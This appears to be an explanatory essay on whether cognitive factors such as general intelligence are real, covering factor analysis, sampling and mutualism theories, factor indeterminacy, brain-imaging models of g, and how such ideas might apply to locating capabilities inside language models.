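# Does brain evidence make cognitive factors real, and what follows for finding capabilities inside AI models?

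## What a latent factor is, and three things its being real could mean

A latent factor is a variable that researchers don't observe directly but infer from correlations between observed scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman developed the method, factor analysis, in 1904 to study intelligence tests, and most of the abilities that such tests measure, including general intelligence, are latent factors. Neuroscientists have since looked for the same abilities in the brain. More recently, AI researchers have begun to reason similarly about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In both fields, a grouping of abilities based on test scores sometimes matches one based on measurements inside the brain or model, and the match looks like evidence that the abilities are real. How good that evidence is depends heavily on what "real" means, and people often use the word to mean different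 things.

People who do well on a test of word meanings also tend to do well on a test where they choose the missing figure in a grid of abstract figures. Knowing what "frugal" means doesn't help with the grid, so psychologists explain the correlation by inferring a factor that both tests reflect. Tests of the same kind usually correlate even more strongly, so psychologists also infer narrower factors, such as vocabulary and reasoning.

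In *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (2020), Eich, Parker and colleagues looked for those narrower factors in the brain. They gave twelve tasks to 114 adults aged 19 to 40 in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Factor analysis of the scores sorted the tasks into four groups of three: memory, reasoning, speed and vocabulary. The researchers then made an average activity map for each task and measured how similar each pair of maps was in the regions that both tasks activated. Factor analysis of those similarities produced the same four groups.

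The result is appealing but slightly fragile. With three factors instead of four, memory and reasoning merge in the scores, whereas speed and vocabulary merge in the brain maps. Eich and colleagues chose four partly because the scores and brain maps agree at that number, and they call such a choice "somewhat arbitrary" when several solutions fit. The two analyses also compare different things, since the score correlations are calculated across people and the map similarities across locations in an averaged brain. People with stronger activity in the memory regions did remember better (a correlation of .31), but the researchers found no such relation for reasoning, speed or vocabulary.

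### From correlations to a factor

The simplest factor model has one factor and one equation per test:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{loading}_i \times \text{factor} + \text{error}_i$$

Here the scores and the factor are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The loading is how strongly test *i* reflects the factor. The error covers everything specific to that test, such as its particular questions or a lucky guess. Errors are assumed to be unrelated to the factor and to one another.

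The equations for tests *i* and *j* imply that the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. When scores are standardized, the correlation is the average, across people, of one score times the other. Multiplying the two equations gives four terms, three of which contain an error and average to zero. The fourth is loading_i × loading_j × factor², and factor² averages to 1, which leaves loading_i × loading_j.

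Some real loadings make this concrete. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, a study of the French edition of a widely used intelligence test for children, contains general-factor loadings of .703 for Vocabulary, .653 for Matrix Reasoning (the grids) and .616 for Digit Span, in which children repeat strings of digits. If the general factor were all these tests shared, their correlations would be:

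| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and Matrix Reasoning | .703 × .653 | .46 |
| Vocabulary and Digit Span | .703 × .616 | .43 |
| Matrix Reasoning and Digit Span | .653 × .616 | .40 |

Researchers have to work in the other direction, from correlations to loadings. For Vocabulary, the squared loading is .46 × .43 / .40, or about .49, which gives back a loading of roughly .70. The squared loading also shows that the factor accounts for about half of the differences between children in Vocabulary scores.

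Three tests prove very little, though, because they give only three correlations, and the model can adjust its three loadings to reproduce nearly any set of positive correlations exactly. Twelve tests give 66 correlations for 12 loadings, so the model can fail to fit, and a model with a single factor usually does. The French analysis also has four group factors for narrower abilities. Loadings on these factors add about .04 to the correlation between Vocabulary and Matrix Reasoning and subtract about .06 from the one between Vocabulary and Digit Span.

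When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold, and they call the general factor extracted from it *g*. They disagree about what produces the pattern, and a single underlying cause is only one candidate.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

Most researchers now arrange the factors in a hierarchy called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes the model as having about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

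*What do neuroanatomical networks reveal about the ontology of human cognitive abilities?* (Kristanto, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers five abilities. Fluid reasoning is solving unfamiliar problems, as in the grids. Comprehension knowledge is what a person has learned, especially vocabulary. Memory has roughly its everyday meaning, and speed is how fast someone gets through easy tasks. Executive function covers working memory, switching between tasks and holding back an unwanted response. Unlike the other four, it comes from a literature separate from the CHC tradition.

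Psychologists still revise the hierarchy. They used to treat learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as one broad ability, but now treat them as two. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* lists broad domains that still need better mapping, including emotional intelligence, touch and smell. So a brain map that is said to match the structure of human abilities matches one version of that structure.

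### Three claims

Someone who calls a factor real may be making any of these claims:

1. The **summary claim**: the factor compresses and predicts scores. This leaves open what produces them.
2. The **common-cause claim**: one property, varying between individuals, produces the correlations.
3. The **component claim**: a separable part of the system carries out the ability, so that removing the part impairs that ability and spares others.

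The summary claim is modest, but it can fail. It would count against the claim if the correlations differed greatly from the products of the loadings, or if the factor did not help predict scores on further tests. The claim can also hold for one purpose and fail for another. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do nine tasks on about 100 days each. Correlations between people were useful for predicting how one person would compare with another. After removing slow trends such as practice, the researchers used the same correlations to predict how well a person would do on a task each day from that day's other scores. For almost all the tasks, this worked no better than guessing the person's own average every day.

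An influence that changes the scores in the wrong proportions would be evidence against the common-cause claim. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, proved that if outside influences reach the scores only through the factor, their effects must be proportional to the loadings. For example, if the three French tests shared only the general factor, a course might raise Vocabulary by .20 of a standard deviation purely by raising that factor. The factor would then have risen by .20/.703, or about .28, and Matrix Reasoning should rise by about .19 and Digit Span by about .18. A course that raised Vocabulary but left the other two unchanged would refute the claim in this strict form, however well the one-factor model had fitted beforehand.

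The test also works without an experiment, using any variable related to the scores. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a questionnaire on satisfaction with life and to later deaths among the people who had answered it, and found strong evidence against a single "life satisfaction" factor behind the answers. They note that after such a rejection, the factor might still be one influence among several, or there might be several factors, or none. For example, a vocabulary course can raise vocabulary scores by teaching words, without changing any underlying factor.

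The common-cause claim concerns differences between people, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that it does not carry over to what happens inside one person. We can say that Einstein would outscore someone else because he is more intelligent without implying that a quantity called intelligence was at work in him as he answered. In their view, even a thousand clean replications of the general factor across people would not establish that it was. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Daily scores collected by Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that the structure of differences between people is very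 different from the structure of variation within them. On a measure of how evenly all nine tasks share one general dimension, with a maximum of 3, differences between people scored 2.93, while day-to-day variation within people scored 1.06 after slow trends were removed.

Testing the component claim requires another kind of evidence, which comes from removing the part or finding a case where injury has removed it. If the ability survives, the claim is wrong about that part. If the ability is lost along with everything else, the part matters but isn't specific to that ability. A map of which regions are active during a task cannot settle this, since a region can be active even if the task could be done just as well without it.

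### Why none of the claims follows from another

Researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, which tend to go together, and the resulting number may predict a person's health quite well. That is enough for the summary claim. But as Borsboom and colleagues point out, a pay rise raises someone's status, not the other way round. Statisticians call this a formative model, because the index is made out of its indicators. In a reflective model, such as the factor model above, the latent variable instead causes the scores.

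Psychologists nearly always choose the reflective model. Borsboom and colleagues think this choice implies that the latent variable is more than a summary of the data, because an estimate of someone's ability can be wrong only if that ability has a true value. They concede that a good fit does not show that the variable exists, and cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, scored as test answers, fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly.

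A common cause need not be a component. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings in different places correlate because temperature drives all of them, and factor analysis would recover temperature. Temperature is a common cause of the readings, but it is not a removable part of the room. The paper also points out that a general factor in test scores does not imply a general intelligence module in the brain.

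A component can also exist without a corresponding factor. Brakes are a separate component of a car, since a car without them can still steer and accelerate. But stopping distances hardly vary in a fleet of identical new cars, so no braking factor will emerge from correlations across the fleet. Factor analysis relies on differences between individuals, so it can't detect a part that works equally well in all of them.

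Only the inference from common cause to summary comes close to holding without further assumptions. If a single property produced all the correlations in exactly the way the equation describes, one number would summarise them. Even this requires the property's effects to be linear and the errors to be uncorrelated.

### The parts of a language model

All three claims have counterparts for AI. Researchers can give many language models the same tests and correlate the scores across models, as psychologists do across people. The component claim is about the inside of a single model, and explaining it requires some vocabulary.

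A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in a stack of layers adds something to that list. In the standard design, the transformer, a layer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token's numbers separately. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary with the text.

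*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. A candidate "part" may therefore be a set of neurons, or a pattern spread across many of them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Ablation means removing or replacing the activity of part of a network to see what performance is lost. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, sets the activations of chosen neurons to zero. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that is enough to produce the network's behaviour on a task.

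A circuit can suffice for a behaviour without being necessary to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, for which the model was already fairly sure of the next word. For 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave that word, and the median circuit needed only 12. Ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing in the one case the researchers used as a reference. But for some prompts, much of the probability remained even when they ablated the small circuit itself, which suggests that other pathways in the network support the same word. Those circuits don't meet the component claim, which needs a part whose removal does damage.

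## The general factor in human test scores

The idea of a general factor dates from 1904, when Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared how well people did at school with how finely they could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights. He tested 123 people, most of them children. For boys at one preparatory school, leaving out the non-musicians, he reported these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
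|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Mathematics | | | | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | | | | | .40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, so this is an early example of a positive manifold. Spearman noticed that the measures kept nearly the same order in every column, which a single factor would explain. If each correlation is the product of two loadings, the Classics correlations should be a fixed multiple of the Mathematics ones. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch. Spearman thought the pattern was far too regular to be chance. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on one common function "or group of functions", a qualification his critics could easily have accepted.

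After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that the general factor explained 99% of the differences in Classics, 74% in mathematics, 49% in music and 19% in judging weights. The highest figures are hard to believe, since one of his corrected correlations was 1.04 and a true correlation cannot exceed 1. In modern test batteries, the general factor usually explains about 40% of the differences in scores. For the three French tests in the previous section, the squared loadings give 49%, 43% and 38%.

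If *g* is one thing, different sets of tests should yield the same *g*. Spearman checked this with twelve random pairs of groups of measures, estimating the correlation between the element common to one group and the element common to the other. The corrected correlations averaged 1.00, with a typical deviation of only .05. Later researchers also found close agreement between the general factors of large modern test batteries. But closely related subjects also share something narrower than *g*. In Spearman's data, the element common to two Latin exercises correlated only .86 with the element common to two French ones.

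### The case for a common cause

Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who did most to defend *g* in the late twentieth century, called it "a biologically based variable". One reason to believe in such a variable is that the tests have little in common on the surface. Judging which of two notes is higher requires no Latin, so shared knowledge poorly explains a correlation of .66 between the two skills.

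Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck, used similar evidence against theories that attribute the correlations between tests to overlapping skills. According to van der Maas and colleagues, the two psychologists pointed out that some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings. They also noted that scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but sometimes correlate strongly, whereas repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly. These findings would count against such theories, but van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the findings are.

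*g* also predicts outcomes outside of tests. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander cite studies in which it predicted job performance and the risk of death. In one study, intelligence at age 11 accounted for between 20% and 60% of the differences in school achievement at 16, depending on the subject. In another, intelligence predicted later achievement but achievement did not predict later intelligence, which is what we would expect if intelligence affects schooling and not the reverse. These results don't show that intelligence is a single property, because a summary of many separate advantages could also precede exam results and predict them just as well.

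A positive manifold, in which all tests correlate positively, doesn't by itself show that a single factor underlies the scores. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected that such correlations can require any number of dimensions. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate .6, two speed tests correlate .6, and each vocabulary test correlates .2 with each speed test. If a single factor explained these correlations, each would equal the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Multiplying the vocabulary correlation by the speed correlation would then give the same result as multiplying two vocabulary-speed correlations that together involve all four tests. The products are .36 and .04, so one factor is not enough. Turkheimer says that real test batteries have never been one-dimensional either.

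Defenders of *g* can accept this, since the CHC model already has narrower factors below *g*. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) notes that these narrower abilities improve long-term forecasts. The common-cause claim then becomes the weaker claim that one property contributes to all the correlations, while others contribute to some of them. It still lacks an account of what the shared property is. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research has produced no consensus on this.

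### Thomson's sampling theory

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. Each die stood for some influence on performance, and the score on a "test" was the total of several dice. Two tests correlated if they shared dice. He set up ten tests with 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and none of the other 36 counted towards more than five tests.

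Thomson and his students threw the full set 36 times, once for each member of an imaginary class. They applied Spearman's criterion, which should come to about 1 if there is a general factor. It came to 1.04, and a stricter version came to 1.01. Thomson also worked out the correlations to expect from his dice and compared them with those from a set that did include a general factor. They differed by .016 on average, and he calculated that telling the two sets apart would take more than a thousand people.

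Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which Spearman considered a weakness. Thomson replied that an arrangement only had to be possible to show that the criterion could be met without a general factor. He didn't claim to have refuted general ability, and he called its existence "an entirely open question".

In later work he let chance decide the overlaps. Suppose that the mind contains a large number *N* of independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test calls on. Test *i* calls on each element with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of every other test. It therefore includes about *p*ᵢ*N* elements, and its variance is also about *p*ᵢ*N*. Tests *i* and *j* have about *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* elements in common, and only these contribute to the covariance between their scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the expected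 correlation:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N}\,\sqrt{p_j N}}=\sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

A single factor with loadings of √*p*ᵢ and √*p*ⱼ would produce exactly this result. For example, if three tests call on fractions of .25, .49 and .64 of 1,000 elements, the matching loadings are .5, .7 and .8.

| Tests | Elements in each | Expected overlap | Correlation from sampling | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
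| A and B | 250 and 490 | 122.5 | .35 | .5 × .7 = .35 |
| A and C | 250 and 640 | 160 | .40 | .5 × .8 = .40 |
| B and C | 490 and 640 | 313.6 | .56 | .7 × .8 = .56 |

Actual random draws would differ slightly from these figures, but less so as the number of elements grows. Tests can also all correlate with one another when almost no element affects every test. If each of ten tests depended on a random half of the elements, only about one element in a thousand would affect all ten, yet every pair of tests would correlate at about .5.

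So we cannot tell from a factor model's good fit whether one cause or thousands produced the correlations. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the sampling theory. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) calls the sampling and factor models statistically indistinguishable, while stressing how differently they depict the brain. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a proof that a population of two distinct types of people can yield the same means and correlations as one continuous factor. The correlations therefore don't establish that *g* is a matter of degree.

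Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's elements are just general ability cut into small pieces. On this view, each element can contribute to any test, and the fraction of elements a test uses corresponds to its *g* loading. The argument has some merit. The sum of each person's 1,000 elements correlates .5, .7 and .8 with the three tests, and the tests no longer correlate among people with the same total. The total therefore satisfies every equation of the one-factor model.

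It is still a total, though, of elements that vary independently, and this matters when someone intervenes. Raising every element by the same amount would raise the standardized scores in proportion to the loadings, just as raising a single common cause would. Raising only one element would improve the tests that depend on it and leave the rest unchanged. Nobody can run this experiment because nobody knows what the elements are. Tredoux makes the related complaint that the theory never explains how the elements divide up a problem or combine their answers. That is fair, but *g* has no agreed mechanism either.

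*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) sketches a tentative way to distinguish the accounts using test scores alone. If we plotted each person's expected scores on three tests as a point in space, a single factor would put all the points on one line, since everyone's expected scores would rise and fall together. If the tests instead sampled from more than three elements, the points would not seem to be restricted to a line. But real scores also contain noise, which would scatter the points under either account.

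In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of sampling theory with more psychological detail. Under this theory, many kinds of tests use the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, and each kind also uses processes of its own. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of a puzzle's rules may fail it despite excellent spatial skills. Test scores correlate because most tests use these shared processes, and *g* summarises the overlap but is not itself one of the processes. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the theory predicts particular patterns of correlation among tests, so it is compatible with fewer possible results than Thomson's theory, which left its elements unspecified. Researchers have also tried to test sampling theories using brain activity and the effects of brain damage.

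### Abilities that help one another grow

Sampling theories assume that tests overlap, but in 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation that works even if each test measures a separate ability. In their model, called mutualism, growth in one ability can help another grow. For example, a child who understands more language can learn more from explanations, and a child who reasons better can work out more of what people mean.

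Van der Maas and colleagues adapt an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{M_{ij}x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a child's current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach without help. *K*ᵢ depends on the child's genes and environment. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

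$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\ne i}M_{ij}x_j$$

so each adult ability is its own limit plus contributions from the others. Take just two abilities, with *M* equal to .2 in both directions and limits that are equally variable and unrelated across children. The first ability ends up proportional to *K*₁ + .2*K*₂, and the second to *K*₂ + .2*K*₁. Their correlation works out at 2 × .2/(1 + .2²), or about .38, even though no single source of differences existed at the start.

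When all the interactions are equally strong, the model implies the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that it also explains findings that a factor model alone does not, including why early childhood performance predicts later intelligence poorly and why the heritability of *g* increases with age. The model simplifies heavily, for example by giving every child the same interaction strengths, an assumption its proponents doubt.

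The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable from about age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. He also argued that such interactions would be unlikely to produce a pattern that a single factor could describe so well. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. When the interactions are all equal, mutualism can produce exactly the same pattern as a single factor.

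Training experiments should be more informative, because under mutualism an improvement in one ability should eventually spread to others. Transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones. Van der Maas and colleagues consider this compatible with their model, because a few weak interactions are enough to make all the correlations positive. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute. They also accept that *g*, sampling and mutualism could all contribute.

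### Factor indeterminacy

Even if the single-factor model is exactly right, the test scores don't fully determine how much of the factor each person has. Statisticians call this factor indeterminacy.

Let *R*² be the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict. We can split the factor into a predicted part, with variance *R*², and a remainder, with variance 1 − *R*², that is unrelated to every test. Now build a second version of the factor by keeping the predicted part and reversing the sign of the remainder. It has the same variance, the same loadings and the same uncorrelated errors, so it satisfies the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions is the variance they share minus the variance that points in opposite directions:

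$$R^2-(1-R^2)=2R^2-1$$

For the tests with loadings of .5, .7 and .8, *R*² is about .75. Two equally valid versions of the factor can therefore correlate as low as .51, so someone well above average on one may be about average on the other. At an *R*² of .5, the two versions can be uncorrelated. Adding tests raises both figures: twelve tests that each load .7 give an *R*² of about .92 and a minimum correlation of .84.

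Indeterminacy does not undermine the summary claim, because predictions from the scores use only the predicted part. It is more of a problem for the common-cause claim, since at most one version can be the cause and the battery gives no reason to pick either. Evidence from outside the battery might provide one. For example, a brain measurement that correlated with the remainder would favour one version over the other.

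### Do the models require a real factor?

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists cannot avoid these problems by treating *g* as just a convenient number, because that view is inconsistent with the models they use. If a latent variable were only a weighted sum of particular scores, tests *a* and *b* would define one variable, tests *b* and *c* would define another, and it would make no sense to ask whether all three measure the same thing. An examiner also could not give different questions to different people and place everyone on one scale, as adaptive tests do.

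An instrumentalist may instead treat the latent variable as a tool for prediction. Borsboom and colleagues object that this view offers no principled reason to weight the tests as the factor model does, and cannot explain why the tool works. The objection about weights seems answerable, because an instrumentalist can use whichever weights predict best, even if they differ from the factor model's. Godman and Bellander describe a similar option of keeping *g* in psychology for its predictive success without assuming that it corresponds to something inside each person. They recognise that the correlations would still need explaining. In effect, the instrumentalist makes the summary claim but not the other two.

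In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (2008), Hood defends realism about abilities, arguing that psychometric practice requires treating them as real, whatever its practitioners profess, and that this commitment is harmless and productive. But he argues that *g* makes sense only as a relation between individuals and has no causal role inside any of them. Models of *g* can still constrain theories of the individual mind. For instance, a theory of how people solve problems is in doubt if it implies that unrelated tests should not correlate.

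Borsboom and colleagues use an example to show why one might deny *g* a role inside the individual. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, remembers how addition works, tries a few rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes memory and insight, but not general intelligence as a further step. Two people with the same level of *g* may also reach the answer differently, or fail for different reasons.

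Patterns across people can even be the reverse of those within a person. In Godman and Bellander's example, anyone who speeds up their writing makes more mistakes, yet people who write faster than others tend to be more accurate. A factor found across people may likewise tell us little about any one of them. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations in which each person's performance over time followed a different structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well.

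Someone in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so for height, a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between people. Researchers would have to show something similar for intelligence before applying findings about differences between people to a single person. The daily scores collected by Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that they can't assume this.

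As Borsboom reports it, Weinberger argues that the cause lies within the person. If a variable has an effect in a population, it must have one in at least some part of that population, and he takes this to mean in at least one person. So if *g* causes differences in test scores, changing John's *g* should change John's scores. Borsboom replies that *g* is a relative measure. A *g* score of 1 means only that John is ahead of about 84% of people. We could lower it to 0 by making John less able or by making everyone else more able, and either way his standing on the tests would fall.

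This makes a purely between-person reading of causation coherent, though Borsboom doesn't find it plausible or useful. People who search for genes for intelligence, or for its basis in the brain, want to know about something inside an individual like John. Weinberger's requirement is closer to what they need, and it makes the common-cause claim much harder to establish.

In a later chapter, Borsboom says he spent years trying to explain how traits such as general intelligence cause answers to test questions, and "failed to provide a believable analysis in causal terms". He could not say, for example, how general intelligence produces an answer to "Who wrote the Iliad?" He now prefers to think of such traits as networks of connected abilities and behaviours. He notes that a network in which everything is connected equally strongly is statistically equivalent to a standard model with one latent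 variable. He finds a common cause convincing in narrower cases. Recalling five digits and recalling nine, both while counting backwards from 100, plausibly depend on the same working memory capacity, and he can explain how differences in that capacity become differences in scores.

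## Two statistical models of how a factor relates to the brain

Many biological features correlate with *g*. *Intelligence and the brain* (Kievit, van Rooijen and colleagues, 2012) lists cortical thickness and grey matter density, but also height and uric acid levels. So a correlation with *g* reveals little about what *g* is. A year earlier, in *Mind the gap*, Rogier Kievit, Denny Borsboom and others had suggested a way to learn more by turning two philosophical theories of how the mind relates to the brain into statistical models that could be tested against data.

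Under identity theory, a mental property is a physical property of the brain. If that is true of *g*, intelligence tests and brain scans are two ways of measuring the same thing. Under supervenience theory, two people cannot differ mentally without differing physically, but different brains can produce the same mental state. A brain scan would then measure some of the physical properties that together determine *g*, rather than *g* itself.

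### The two models in equations

Kievit and his co-authors link identity theory to a reflective model, in which *g* is the common cause of the test scores and the brain measures:

$$\text{test}_i=\lambda_i\,g+\varepsilon_i\qquad\qquad \text{brain}_j=\kappa_j\,g+\delta_j$$

Here λ and κ are loadings, and ε and δ are errors unrelated to *g* and to one another. A region's grey matter enters the model in the same way as a vocabulary test.

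They link supervenience to a formative model, also called a MIMIC model (for "multiple indicators, multiple causes"):

$$g=w_1\,\text{brain}_1+w_2\,\text{brain}_2+\dots+\zeta\qquad\qquad \text{test}_i=\lambda_i\,g+\varepsilon_i$$

Each *w* is the weight of one brain measure, and ζ is the part of *g* that the brain measures don't explain. Only the brain side of this model is formative. The test scores still reflect *g*, as in an ordinary factor model.

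Only the reflective model restricts how the brain measures correlate with each other. In that model, two brain measures correlate only because both depend on *g*, so their correlation must be the product of their loadings, just as it is for two tests. If both load .3, they should correlate .3 × .3 = .09, and a correlation of .5 or −.2 would count against the model. The formative model starts from the brain measures and has no equation for them, so the correlation between them does not affect its fit.

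Kievit and colleagues compare the two possibilities to height and physical fitness. Height is a single property, and the only problem is how to measure it accurately. Fitness depends on lung capacity, metabolic rate and other properties, so it would be a mistake to look for a single part of the body that is fitness. Lung capacity can contribute to fitness whether or not people with large lungs also have a high metabolic rate.

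The formative model does restrict how brain measures relate to the tests. Brain measures can affect the tests only through *g*, so the correlation between a test and a brain measure must equal the test's loading times the correlation between *g* and that brain measure. In the study described below, verbal comprehension loaded .675 on *g* and processing speed loaded .479, so every brain measure should correlate about 1.4 times as strongly with verbal comprehension as with speed. A region that correlated with speed alone would violate this proportionality, which is the same one VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used to test for a common cause.

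### A test with eighty people

Kievit and colleagues fitted the models to data from 80 people aged 18 to 29, who took the Dutch version of a standard adult intelligence test. The test gave four scores: verbal comprehension, perceptual organization, working memory and processing speed. Scans provided eight brain measures, four of grey matter density in particular regions and four of white matter, the nerve fibres that connect regions.

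The researchers also tried two intermediate models, in which the brain measures reflect one or two factors of their own that correlate with *g*. The chi-square in the table below measures the gap between the correlations that a model implies and the observed ones. If the model is correct, the chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were correct.

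| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective: tests and brain measures all reflect *g* | 120.0 | 54 | < .001 |
| One separate brain factor | 119.7 | 53 | < .001 |
| Two separate brain factors | 73.0 | 45 | .005 |
| Formative: brain measures jointly determine *g* | 32.2 | 26 | .19 |

Only the formative model fits acceptably, but it had the easier test. Eight brain measures have 28 correlations among them, which the reflective model has to reproduce and the formative model takes as given. Any correlations that fit the reflective model will also fit the formative one. If a single factor produced all the scores and brain measures, the formative equations would still hold, with the brain measures weighted to best predict that factor. The evidence against the reflective model is therefore its own large misfit, not the formative model's good fit.

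The reflective model could have failed simply because two of the white-matter measures come from places about two centimetres apart in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Their loadings are −.218 and −.224, so the model predicts a correlation of only .05 between them. Anything else the two places have in common would make the model fail, even if *g* were a single property of the brain that affected both. The result therefore refutes the strict claim that these measures have nothing in common except *g*, but it is weaker evidence against the looser idea that one biological property underlies *g*.

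The way the researchers chose the brain regions is a bigger worry. They scanned all 80 people twice and used the first scans to find where grey or white matter correlated most strongly with IQ. For each kind of tissue, they chose two places with positive correlations and two with negative ones, then measured those places in the second scans. This reduces the risk of coincidences from scanner noise, but not from who happened to take part. Choosing places by their correlation with overall IQ also favours those related to all four scores over those related to, say, speed alone. That makes the proportional pattern the formative model requires more likely to appear.

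Eighty people is also a small sample for models this complicated. An observed correlation of .30 would be compatible with a true correlation between about .09 and .49, so the study could easily have missed moderate departures from proportionality. In the model with two brain factors, one grey-matter measure has a loading of 1.07, which would mean that the factor explains more than 100% of the differences in that measure. Impossible values like this often appear when a sample is too small for the model. The participants also averaged between 111 and 117 on the four scores, compared with 100 in the general population. Kievit and colleagues call their preference for the formative model tentative and acknowledge that the model unrealistically assumes that brain measurements contain no error.

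A later paper, *Beyond a bigger brain*, gives a better idea of how much of *g* such models can explain. Its six structural measures together accounted for 18–21% of the differences in intelligence. Brain volume alone explained about 12%, and cortical thickness added about 5%. The remaining four-fifths or so is in ζ, which could include unmeasured properties of the brain as well as errors in the measured ones.

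### The same *g* from different brains

If the formative model is right, two people can have the same level of *g* for different physical reasons. In the fitted model, grey matter in one frontal region has a weight of .295, and a long tract of fibres between the front and back of the brain has a weight of .419. Being one standard deviation above average in that grey matter, and average in everything else, therefore raises a person's *g* by .295. Being .70 of a standard deviation above average on the tract measure, and average in everything else, raises it by nearly the same amount (.70 × .419, or about .29). Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different physical states realise the same mental state.

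Any weighted sum allows such trade-offs, so they follow from the form of the model and are not a separate finding about these 80 people. Two people with the same *g* can have different scans under either model, but the reflective model treats the differences as irrelevant to *g*, while the formative model treats them as different ways of being equally intelligent. If the formative model is right, it would be a mistake to search for the one neural property that *g* consists of, and researchers should expect many contributors of different kinds.

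Other findings are consistent with this. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay notes that people with the same IQ can differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of network activity. He also describes a study in which men who were better at mathematics showed more brain activity while solving mathematics questions, but the researchers found no significant relation between activity and ability in women.

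The formative model still makes *g* the common cause of the correlations between tests, even though no single property of the brain corresponds to it. This combination is slightly awkward, as the comparison with fitness shows. Strong legs help a cyclist more than a kayaker, so the ingredients of fitness don't improve every sport in the same proportions. If *g* resembles fitness, its ingredients should also affect tests unevenly, which the model rules out. Thomson's sampling theory also predicts unevenness if each brain region contains only some of his elements. A much larger study, with regions chosen using data from other people, could test for it.

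### Whether the result favours supervenience

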